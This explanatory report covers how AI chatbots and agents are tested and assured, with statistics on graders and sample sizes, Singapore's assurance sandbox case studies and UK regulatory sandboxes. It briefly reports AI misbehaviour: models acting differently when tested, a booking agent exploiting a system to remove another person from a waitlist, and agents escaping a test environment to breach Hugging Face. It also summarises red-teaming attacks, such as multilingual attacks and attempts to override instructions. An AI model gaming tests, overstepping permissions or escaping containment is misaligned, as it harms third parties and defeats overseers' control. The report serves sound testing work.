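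Suppose a grader catches 80% of the chatbot's failures and wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. If the chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 are bad, the grader flags 16 of the bad answers and 49 of the 980 good ones. Those 65 flags give a reported failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If the pass mark were 95%, the chatbot would fail even though 98% of its answers were good.

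The tester can correct for this. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *r* the reported rate, *s* the share of failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate consists of the real failures it catches plus the false alarms:

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *r* − *f* = (*s* − *f*) × *p*, and therefore:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

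With the figures above, *p* = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The tester has to estimate *s* and *f*, and small errors in either matter. Suppose the grader flags ten of 200 answers that human experts approved. That gives an *f* of 5%, but with a sample this size the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. If *f* is 3%, the corrected failure rate is about 4.5%. If *f* is above 6.5%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

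A better method is for people to review all 65 flagged answers. They would find the 16 real failures. Dividing 16 by 0.80, the share of failures the grader catches, gives 20, or 2% of the 1,000 answers. This method doesn't require *f*, but the tester still has to know what share of failures the grader misses. A good chatbot produces few failures from which to measure that share, so testers may need to write some wrong answers themselves and check whether the grader flags them.

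### What a clean result proves

Suppose the grading is perfect and the chatbot answers 300 independent prompts without a failure. It may never fail, or it may fail rarely and have passed by chance. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 300 prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 2%, that chance is about 1 in 400. At 0.5%, it is 22%.

The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

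(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly three divided by the number of prompts. If the bank has 100,000 conversations a month and each is like one test prompt, the clean result is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures a month. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

The bound falls slowly as the number of prompts grows. Testing 50 prompts, the upper end of IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, with no failures gives a bound of about 6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. According to a footnote in the kit, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure. The correct number is about 92,000, so the footnote is still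 right to conclude that brute force may be impractical.

Scores with some failures are uncertain too. The bank's 480 correct answers out of 500 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 94% to 97%. A chatbot with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would score 96% or better in roughly one test out of six. So although the bank passed, the test didn't firmly establish that its chatbot meets the 95% mark.

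This arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions may be wrong. The 680 prompts came from 68 questions, so they provide less evidence than 680 unrelated prompts would, because a chatbot that misunderstands one question will probably misunderstand its variations. Customers ask about things that the tester did not think of, and their questions change when interest rates rise. They also hold longer conversations. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, nearly 5% of conversations with five replies will contain an error. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently.

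A high average score can also hide poor results on one topic. For example, the application might correctly answer 445 of the bank's 450 questions about full repayment but only 35 of its 50 about partial repayment. The overall score would still be 96% (480 of 500), but a customer who wants to repay part of a loan would have a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer. IMDA therefore recommends breaking down results by topic, repeating tests to see how much the scores vary, and reading each failure, which is sometimes the grader's mistake rather than the application's.

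A useful report gives readers enough to make these judgements themselves. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) argues that prospective users need to know the conditions of a test, how uncertain its results are and how far they apply in the user's own setting. Crick was writing about a consultation by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement. The consultation closed on 9 October 2026 and will help decide which testing problems the laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement works on first.

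### How far inside the tester can look

A tester with no special access can send messages and read the replies, just as a customer can. This is enough to measure how often the chatbot is wrong and to try direct attacks. It is also realistic, because customers use the whole application, not its separate parts. But the tester can rarely tell why an answer was wrong, and may not notice when the chatbot got an answer right by luck.

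If the bank also shares its logs, the tester can see which documents the chatbot found before it answered. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. The bank would fix the first problem by improving the search and might fix the second by changing the system prompt. The tester may also find in the logs that the chatbot gave the correct early repayment fee after retrieving a page about mortgages. That answer would pass an output test, but it gives little reason to trust the chatbot's other answers.

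A tester who controls the application's parts can switch off the output filter and repeat the test to see how much the chatbot's safety depends on the filter. They can also plant a unique invented phrase in a confidential file and see whether any user can get the chatbot to repeat it. Without that control, a tester who finds no leaks has shown only that the questions they tried produced none.

Full internal access also covers the foundation model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its developer's training records. A tester could then search the data for personal information the model might have memorised, study the model's internal workings for signs of hidden behaviour, or retrain a copy to see what it would do without its safeguards. The bank cannot offer any of this, but testers can diagnose most faults in the document search, the filters and the instructions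 if they have access to everything the bank built itself.

### What changes when the application can act

Suppose the bank now lets the chatbot change payment dates. It has become an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a second guide for such systems, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it has four steps:

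1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and the logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

The main change is in the third step. A customer asks to move a payment from the 1st to the 15th, and the agent replies that the payment is now due on the 15th. The reply is true, so a tester who read only the reply would record a success. But the log might show that the agent first opened the account of another customer with the same surname, or changed the wrong loan and then changed it back.

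The kit therefore checks which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited recent incidents, including one in which an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. That agent might have passed a test that checked only whether its user got a place.

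Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. An agent that handles each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. Several routes to the same result may be acceptable, so the tester can't just compare the log with one approved sequence. It is often easier to list actions the agent must never take, such as opening someone else's account, and search the logs for them, though this works only if the logs are complete.

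The test also needs a safe place to run, usually a copy of the bank's systems that can't make real payments. The copy will differ from the original in some ways, and it must also keep the application from getting out. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software.

Methods for testing agents are newer than those for chatbots. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers on the new kit. It had already published advice on deploying agents, which it revised in May as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Several countries' AI safety institutes have also jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, as Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* describes.

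### When the model changes

The bank's test report stops applying when the supplier replaces the foundation model, even if the bank changes nothing. The new model may be better on average but fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed, such as to quote only current rates.

The bank's own repairs carry the same risk. IMDA warns that changing the system prompt to fix one kind of failure can cause another. It recommends repeating the original benchmarks after any significant change, including a new model, system prompt or connection to another system. For scheduled reviews, a smaller selection of the original prompts is enough. Complaints and other feedback may show that the test set needs new questions.

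A small selection of prompts can miss a real decline. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one failure in fifty prompts rises from 39% to 78%, so a single failure is weak evidence that the chatbot got worse. Using the same prompts before and after the update lets the tester see which answers changed. But the bank's staff may gradually tune the chatbot to questions they know, so the tester should withhold some prompts from them.

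The bank can reduce surprises by asking its supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available and to give notice before withdrawing it. It can also grade a random sample of real conversations every month. This avoids the main weakness of a test set, since the questions come from actual customers, but it finds failures only after those customers have received the answers. Complaints alone are a poor substitute, because a borrower who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

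Unless the contract provides for the outside tester to return, the bank also does the retests and monitoring itself. Within a few weeks, the assurance can depend on this first-party evidence, even though the third-party report hasn't changed.

### A proposed standard for the tests

Two competent testers could examine the same chatbot today and report scores of 96% and 90%, because they wrote different questions and used different graders. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make such results easier to reproduce and compare. It would set out methods for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems. It draws on the Starter Kit, among other work, and would be the first international standard of its kind, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). EnterpriseSG is the government agency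 that promotes Singapore's businesses and oversees standards.

The standard was a proposal when the two agencies announced it on 20 April 2026, at the start of a five-day meeting of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI in Singapore. Proposals normally go through several drafts and votes by national standards bodies before publication, a process that often takes years. Until the standard is published, testers can use material from the Starter Kit but cannot claim to conform to the standard.

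## How does Singapore's assurance sandbox work?

IMDA drew some of the Starter Kit's advice from a 2025 pilot in which outside firms tested companies' real AI products. The pilot has since become an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which IMDA runs with the AI Verify Foundation.

### From testing models to testing products

IMDA and the foundation opened an earlier programme, the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, in 2023. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, they wanted a "common language" for evaluating AI, including a baseline of test methods and new benchmarks. Marketing-Interactive listed Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the model developers taking part, along with companies that had their own applications, such as the bank OCBC and the telecoms firm Singtel.

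Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in Paris on 11 February 2025 (*Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). The organisers thought that most work on AI testing still focused on the safety of models and neglected the reliability of the products built on them. Between March and May, 16 testing firms worked with 17 deployers. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, the UK and the US.

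Most of the applications were used in fairly low-risk settings. According to AI Verify Foundation, 12 of the 17 served a company's own staff, and 12 had a person in the loop. Nine were in full production, seven in beta or open to a limited group, and one still in testing. A loan chatbot that answers customers directly would have been one of the riskier entries.

The organisers turned the pilot into the current sandbox on 7 July 2025.

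### From application to case study

The bank in the running example could apply to have its chatbot tested. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a slide deck for prospective participants, lists four conditions. The application must use a large language model or a multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound), although the organisers may make exceptions for older image, video and voice technology. It must be live or intended to go live. The tests must be technical and examine the application, not the bank's paperwork or the foundation model. The exercise must also teach the organisers something new.

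The last condition might be a problem for the bank, because the pilot had already covered banking and chatbots that search documents. In July 2025, the organisers listed agents, data leaks, new industries and more heavily automated testing as examples of what would count as new. The bank would therefore have had a better case once its chatbot could change payment dates. However, the organisers seem to interpret the rule generously, since they later accepted several more chatbots that answer from company documents.

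Testing firms have to qualify for the sandbox too. They must sell AI testing as a product or service, show expertise in techniques such as red teaming and automated grading, and understand the difference between testing a model and testing an application.

The bank would start by submitting an expression of interest, which the organisers assess. The organisers then introduce deployers to testers with compatible aims, but the bank chooses its own tester and negotiates the terms. According to AI Verify Foundation, the bank and the tester have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the organisers publish. Some participants in the pilot had found each other before they joined.

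The deployer and the tester use their own systems for testing, and despite its name, the sandbox does not provide a software environment. In the pilot, ten testers used their own platforms, which was feasible if the application accepted outside connections or the deployer could send suitably anonymised data. Installing a tester's platform inside the deployer's network was difficult in the time available. At least two deployers instead gave the tester access to a staging environment, which is a copy of the live system for trials.

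IMDA does not run the tests, and it sees the results only if the bank or the tester asks to share them and IMDA agrees. The published case study must describe the application, the risks, the test methods, the thresholds for a good or bad result, the difficulties and the effort on each side, but it need not include scores.

Singapore's regulators may take part, at least as observers, to inform their own requirements for AI testing, but a participant can refuse to have them there. Participants receive no regulatory approval, and the organisers do not expect regulators who take part to offer certainty about how they will apply their rules.

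Under these terms, the bank would gain no regulatory certainty from the sandbox. If its chatbot later misled a borrower, the bank could show that it had sought outside testing, but it could not claim that a regulator had approved the chatbot. The terms are easy to misread. Andrews, in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, called the programme a regulatory sandbox and wrote that businesses use sandboxes to gain some regulatory certainty.

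### What the pilot found

Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Some pairs started with a long list of possible risks and narrowed it down, which made their choice of tests easier to defend to a regulator. Others started with what mattered most to the deployer and the people affected, which was often faster but meant they might have to justify their choices afterwards.

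Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported problems with test data, the most common practical difficulty. Only five used public benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. Ten simulated users, including some with unusual requests. Nine used test sets made for the particular application, and seven used red teaming. Historical records were scarce, and those that existed could need new labels from experts or the removal of personal details. The pairs could not use live data from current users.

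The pairs spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time for testing. Most used a few hundred test cases, although two firms used tens or hundreds of thousands. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to design a test than about how reliable these applications were.

Even a standard measure could mean two different things. One version of "faithfulness" is the same as grounding, so a claim counts only if the source documents support it, while another allows any claim the documents do not contradict. If the bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her loan by phone, and the documents do not mention phones, the answer fails the first version and passes the second. A reader who sees only a faithfulness score cannot tell which version the tester used.

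AI Verify Foundation also recommends testing inside the application's pipeline, the sequence of steps between a user's request and the final answer. For example, the testing firm Advai attacked a fact-checking service that runs each query through several steps, and could refine its attacks because it knew what each step passed to the next. This testing takes more effort, so the foundation considers it best suited to high-stakes uses and necessary for agents. Four pairs found that the application did not record enough detail about its intermediate steps.

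Fourteen testers used model graders, and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the graders' decisions. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warned that a grader might be biased if it came from the same model family as the application, but said PwC had not seen this in its own assessments so far. PwC sells tests that use model graders, so an outside check of that finding would be welcome.

The pilot also showed how much testing depends on subject experts, who helped to choose the risks, label the test data, check the graders and interpret the results. Companies generally accepted this in principle but underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take. At the bank, a lending specialist might have to read several hundred answers about repayment on top of her normal job.

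Participants asked for a way to accredit testing firms, and for common standards so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Singapore has since launched an accreditation programme that builds on the sandbox, according to AI Verify Foundation.

### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on the tissue. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that the hospital hoped to deploy the application widely without a person checking every summary. To do so, the hospital needed an automated score that reflected doctors' judgement, and it was unsure whether its existing score, from a popular open-source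 tool, was good enough.

A general-purpose score gives every fact equal weight, so it can hide a serious mistake. An application that gets seven of eight facts right would score 87.5%, even if its one mistake was the number of polyps and made the summary useless.

The tester, a consultancy called SoftServe, divided the task into two parts and tested each using about 100 anonymised past reports, for which experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. The first test compared the application's facts with the experts', and the second compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a program of fixed rules that could work out which recommendation should follow from a given set of facts, which might otherwise have needed a model grader.

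In some cases, the application got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, possibly because the recommendation rested on several criteria. A test of the recommendations alone would have missed these errors. SoftServe also found that its own program left out some unusual cases, so both the test and the application needed correcting.

The work took the two teams about 30 hours. The main difficulty was getting busy specialists to write a scoring guide that covered every situation, and then to label more examples each time the application changed. SoftServe acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. Even if a test on 100 reports found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, which is a lot if nobody checks the summaries. The scores are confidential.

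### A bank's draft emails

Standard Chartered, an international bank, tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The tool combines a client's details and investment preferences with the bank's market views and a separate algorithm's recommendations. A relationship manager then reviews the draft. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank worried mainly about harm to its reputation and breaches of its internal rules, for example if a draft seemed to promise a return.

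The bank gave PwC, the tester, 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each. The bank and PwC then created more profiles, including unusual ones. A model grader checked the drafts for statements that the source data contradicted or did not support. PwC also turned the tool's system prompt into a checklist, and the grader counted how many requirements each draft met. Human experts scored a subset of the drafts in the same way to check the grader.

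This kind of checklist tests whether the tool follows its instructions. If the bank had forgotten to prohibit something, the checklist would probably have omitted it too.

To test robustness, PwC generated several drafts from the same inputs and measured how similar they were. Software converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists, which gives a score from −1 to 1. A high score means that the drafts are similar, but they could still be wrong, because a tool that makes the same mistake every time would also score well.

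Standard Chartered's test was a much larger job than the hospital's. The bank expected to spend about 100 hours on it and PwC about 520, with five people on each side. Before testing could start, both firms spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews, because neither had much precedent to follow. They also struggled to find enough experts and invent realistic clients. PwC could test only the features that were working in the bank's internal pilot.

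The findings are confidential, but in autumn 2025 the bank was applying what it had learned while the tool was still in its pilot stage. Its group chief data officer, Mohammed Rahim, told Andrews that the exercise let the bank benchmark its approach against outside ones. In the published document, PwC and Standard Chartered say that nobody should rely on it for any purpose beyond the pilot, and they accept no liability for it, even for negligence.

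### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers the public's questions about topics such as check-in, transit and shops. The airport worked with two testers, and AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes their methods.

PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content. Its automated red teaming tool sent about 27,000 prompts across six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities. A model grader scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted any score of 3 or more as a failure. PRISM Eval did not test factual accuracy, so an answer that gave a traveller the wrong terminal would have passed.

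Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, looked for this sort of mistake by simulating about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base. It checked them for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. Its grader detected invented facts by checking the claims in each reply against the airport's documents. The firm revised its graders three or four times until they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport, and people then reviewed a sample of the results. Halfway through, the airport and Guardrails AI changed their priorities because the same patterns kept appearing in the simulated conversations.

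PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the pilot, which broke its scripts, and the team had to adjust them. It had designed the tool mainly for foundation models, and concluded that future tests of complete chatbots would need more techniques suited to their filters and other parts. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on this half of the work, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems.

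Interpreting the results was the harder problem. PRISM Eval could report how many steps an attack needed, on average, before it succeeded, but the industry has not agreed how many steps an attack should take before a public chatbot counts as robust enough. The firm compared AskMax with bare foundation models, but these lack the chatbot's filters and documents, so the comparison was of limited use. In the end, the airport used its own expectations to decide whether the results were good enough.

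### Who pays

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation do not charge for guidance or introductions, but the tester may charge for its work. The organisers warn that a firm is especially likely to charge if it has already done a free test in the pilot or the sandbox. In July 2025, they were working towards covering part of the fee for deployers, with testing in Singapore as one of the criteria. The foundation mentions "limited funding" on the sandbox's page but does not give an amount.

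The deployer also pays for its own staff's time. Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. At an illustrative rate of S$200 an hour, 100 hours would cost S$20,000, while PwC's 520 hours would cost S$104,000. Running the models cost much less, at a few hundred dollars for Standard Chartered's test.

A large bank can absorb these costs more easily than a start-up. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that the cost and complexity of testing were too great for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. A subsidy would help them pay the tester, but they would still have to find staff to prepare the data and answer questions.

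### What outsiders can learn from the case studies

By May 2026, the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, including those in the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the sandbox itself added 13 in roughly its first ten months.

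The newer applications include accounting agents, a hiring agent and a chatbot that offers children emotional support. Changi General Hospital, the IT company NCS and the chatbot company Fourtitude, all deployers in the pilot, returned with a different tester, a modest sign that they found the first round worthwhile. The testers AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan together carried out eight of the 13 newer tests.

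The organisers did not ask for results in the pilot because they wanted to know how deployers saw the risks, how testers designed and ran their tests, and what both sides learned. Some testers also worried about revealing their proprietary methods or the internal design of the applications, and the organisers took this into account when they wrote up the pilot. Although the organisers do not say so, there is probably a commercial reason too, because few banks would volunteer a product for testing if they had to publish every failure.

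This seems a sensible arrangement for spreading know-how. Another hospital could copy SoftServe's method of checking facts and recommendations separately without knowing how well Changi General Hospital's application scored. But a patient at Changi General Hospital cannot learn from the case study whether the summaries are accurate. A deployer could publish the same account of its methods whether its product did well or badly.

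Like the patient, the organisers do not receive the scores by default. They know that 30 applications went through testing, but not how many failed less often afterwards.

Some participants have chosen to publish more. In 2026, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank had Vulcan attack Jingjai, an assistant that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes 1,276 test cases, made by combining 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in the Roman alphabet.

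Jingjai was supposed to give facts, not recommendations, but it named particular shares when a tester asked in Thai which ones to buy. It also began to reveal how its document search worked, and it showed bias against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. They succeeded less often in Romanised Thai, but only because Jingjai did not fully understand it, so a tester who looked only at the success rates might have wrongly concluded that it was safer in Romanised Thai.

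These findings are more useful to an outsider than a description of methods alone. However, the case study does not give the success rates, so readers cannot tell how much the results differed between languages. With 319 cases for each way of writing, a small difference could be due to chance. The case study also reports no retest to show whether the bank had fixed the problems.

A medical school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published the outcome of a second round. Its voicebot plays a patient so that students can practise asking questions. In AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, the tester, Knovel Engineering, describes asking the same 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, in English and Chinese, and trying to make the voicebot abandon its role. Knovel spent 30 days on the project, partly because it tested many of the combinations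 by hand.

After the school made repairs, the voicebot was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but the updates made its handling of the two languages less stable. The case study gives no failure rates for either round, so it is unclear whether the voicebot improved overall.

IMDA could fill this gap without exposing any one company by asking each pair for failure rates before and after repairs and publishing only the combined results. Both tests would use prompts of similar difficulty that the deployer had not seen. The combined results would be a poor guide to any single product because the applications and tests differ so much, but they would show how often outside testing led to a measurable improvement.

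## How do the UK's regulatory sandboxes for AI work?

UK regulators run separate programmes for the products they oversee, rather than a single equivalent of Singapore's assurance sandbox. The programmes are mainly meant to help regulators learn how existing rules apply to AI and whether those rules need to change. The bank in the running example would take its loan chatbot to the FCA. A company with an AI tool for hospitals would go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and one with a question about personal data would go to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

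The regulator is at the centre of the UK programme, which may not involve an outside tester, whereas in Singapore the organisers introduce a deployer to a testing firm and regulators may watch.

### Advice, live testing and changed rules

A regulatory sandbox can offer advice, supervised live testing or a temporary change of rules.

When a regulator gives advice, it explains how existing rules apply to a new product. A bank might ask whether its chatbot may recommend a particular loan and, if so, what records the bank should keep. The answer could save the bank months of uncertainty, but advice doesn't change the rules or involve testing the chatbot.

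In supervised live testing, real customers use the product while the firm and the regulator watch closely. The bank might let its chatbot answer 1,000 customers and have staff review every reply. If 2% of the replies are wrong, about 20 customers receive bad information, and staff can phone them to correct it. After a full launch with 100,000 conversations a month, the same failure rate would affect about 2,000 customers a month. A small trial protects customers but limits the evidence, because even 1,000 correct replies in a row would not rule out 300 wrong ones a month after launch.

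A temporary change of rules lets a firm do something that the law or a regulator's rulebook normally forbids. For example, a rule might require a person to confirm the terms of every loan. An adviser at the regulator could only tell a bank that the rule exists. If someone with the power to suspend the rule did so for six months, the bank could test how well its chatbot does the job alone.

Most UK sandboxes are advisory, as the government acknowledged in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence on a proposed new sandbox. The table shows what each scheme offers.

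| Scheme | Advice | Supervised live testing | Temporary change of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Regulatory Sandbox (since 2016) | Yes | Yes | The FCA can relax some of its own rules, but not legislation |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Yes | No, firms experiment before launch | No |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| MHRA AI Airlock | Yes | Some real-world testing, run by the firms | No |
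| ICO sandbox | Yes | Firms may run their own trials within the law | No |
| Advisory AI Growth Lab | Yes | Firms may run their own trials within the law | No |
| Full AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Parliament grants the power |

### The FCA's two AI schemes

The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms in what the FCA calls the discovery and experiment phase. It provides computing power that a small firm might struggle to afford. According to TokenRing's *The FCA and Nvidia launch supercharged AI sandbox for fintech* (2025), participants use virtual machines with Nvidia's chips, on a platform supplied by NayaOne. The firms run their own experiments, and customers face little risk because they are not yet using the product. Access to this computing power does not protect a firm from enforcement, although TokenRing calls the scheme a "safe harbor", which could suggest that it does.

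AI Live Testing takes firms that are further along. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), applicants must be close to launch and have a mature proof of concept (POC), a working version that shows the idea is feasible. The FCA wants to help firms out of "POC paralysis", in which a promising prototype never reaches customers. The bank could apply once its chatbot worked and it had a launch plan, but probably not while its staff were still choosing a foundation model.

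Participants get help from the FCA's regulatory staff and its technical partner, Advai, the London testing firm that also took part in Singapore's pilot. The FCA says this help covers governance, risk management and monitoring, among other subjects. The bank, for example, might get help deciding how many wrong answers should stop the trial, who has the authority to stop it, and how quickly that person would hear about a problem.

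Advai is the clearest example of an outside assessor in a UK sandbox, but accounts of its job differ. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) reports that the FCA is working with Advai "to provide the testing". The FCA itself describes broader support to "develop, assess and deploy" AI. A bank testing a chatbot could benefit from the broader help, but a customer should give less weight to a favourable report from Advai if Advai had also helped to redesign the chatbot.

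The first cohort of seven joined in October 2025. They are Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists the eight in the second cohort as Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, UBS, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group. Lloyds entered through Scottish Widows, which was in the first cohort, so the 15 places went to 14 businesses. Their systems range from small language models to agents and neurosymbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit logical rules.

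The FCA's ordinary rules protect customers during a trial. If a bank's chatbot misleads a borrower, the bank is still responsible, even if it recently discussed the chatbot with FCA staff. Supervision can help catch the mistake early, depending on how much of the chatbot's work someone reviews.

A firm leaves when its testing period ends and then decides whether to launch, change or abandon the product. The second cohort began testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026). The FCA has already drawn examples of good and poor practice from both of its AI schemes. In *FS25/5*, its response to feedback on the plans for AI Live Testing, it promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation would be most useful to outsiders if it reported how many products firms changed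 or withdrew because of the tests, which a list of participants can't show.

### The AI Airlock

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024 for medical devices that use AI. The law can treat software as a medical device, depending on its purpose. A program that only types what a doctor dictates may fall outside the rules, while one that influences diagnosis or treatment may need evidence that it is safe and effective.

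The Airlock's main purpose is to find out where existing rules work badly for AI. The MHRA chooses regulatory problems and looks for products that illustrate them, so it may reject a good product that doesn't illustrate one. The pilot ended in April 2025 with four products, after a fifth company, Lenus Health, withdrew. A second phase with seven more products ran until March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the programme has covered 11 innovators and seven regulatory challenges.

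One product from the second phase, TORTUS, listens to conversations between doctors and patients and drafts clinical notes. Its developer wants to update the underlying models often. A long regulatory review of every update would leave doctors using an older and perhaps worse version, but without any review, an update that made TORTUS omit allergies from its notes could reach clinics. DSIT described the task as balancing the pace of updates with patient safety while avoiding excessive bureaucracy.

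The work usually begins with what the MHRA calls simulation workshops, which are round-table discussions where developers, doctors, regulators and academics work through a regulatory problem. Product testing comes next. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped to shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the participants carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and the analysis.

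The test results are therefore first-party evidence. A regulator's advice should improve the design of a test and may discourage a company from choosing an easy one, but MHRA staff did not repeat the measurements. Outside assessors contribute to the programme through Team AB, which represents the UK's approved bodies, the British counterparts of the notified bodies in the PIP case. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* lists Team AB as a partner, which is different from certifying a participant's device. Approved bodies will have to assess many of these devices before they go on sale, so they have good reason to help work out what evidence to ask for.

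Existing medical device law still protects patients, and much of the testing takes place away from live care. A company that completes the programme still needs any approval its device would normally need. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the tests as only a snapshot of the validation that participants are doing.

The MHRA publishes more than Singapore's organisers require. It has released programme reports, workshop summaries, case studies by participants, and an independent evaluation of how well the Airlock ran. That evaluation does not replace an independent test of the devices. The reports are not formal guidance, but their findings informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA on new rules.

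On 6 October 2026, the MHRA announced a third phase of the Airlock, with several years of funding from the health department. It focuses on monitoring devices after they go on sale, and is open to academics and other developers as well as manufacturers. A separate Airlock for AI in mental health, run with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), opened on 23 November.

### OncoFlow's cancer tool

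OncoFlow, one of the four companies in the pilot, built a platform to help doctors decide how to treat cancer. It analyses a patient's clinical notes alongside treatment guidelines. A doctor makes the decision, so the platform's safety depends partly on whether the doctor can recognise a bad suggestion.

This raised the regulatory question of explainability, meaning how well a user can understand why a system produced a particular output. If the platform suggests chemotherapy before surgery, the doctor needs to see which details in the notes led to the suggestion and which guideline supports it. A vague explanation, such as "based on the patient's history", would not let the doctor notice that the platform had relied on an old scan. Existing rules require manufacturers to show that a device is safe in use, but they do not specify how much explanation is enough for this kind of system.

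According to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), OncoFlow tested its approach in simulated clinical settings. This made it possible to examine how clinicians used the platform without putting a patient's treatment at risk. The team then made its explanation tools clearer and easier for clinicians to use. The Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that studies data governance, concluded that the process had validated the company's approach.

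"Validated" is a strong word for this evidence, because the overview gives no figure for how often doctors caught a wrong suggestion, before or after the changes. An explanation can also make matters worse, because doctors may be more likely to trust a bad recommendation when it comes with a well-written reason. To test for this, a company could plant errors in some of the simulated cases and compare how many doctors caught with and without the explanation. If doctors caught 60% of the errors without the explanation, catching 80% with it would suggest that it helps, while catching 50% would mean the company should remove or rewrite it, even if the doctors liked it.

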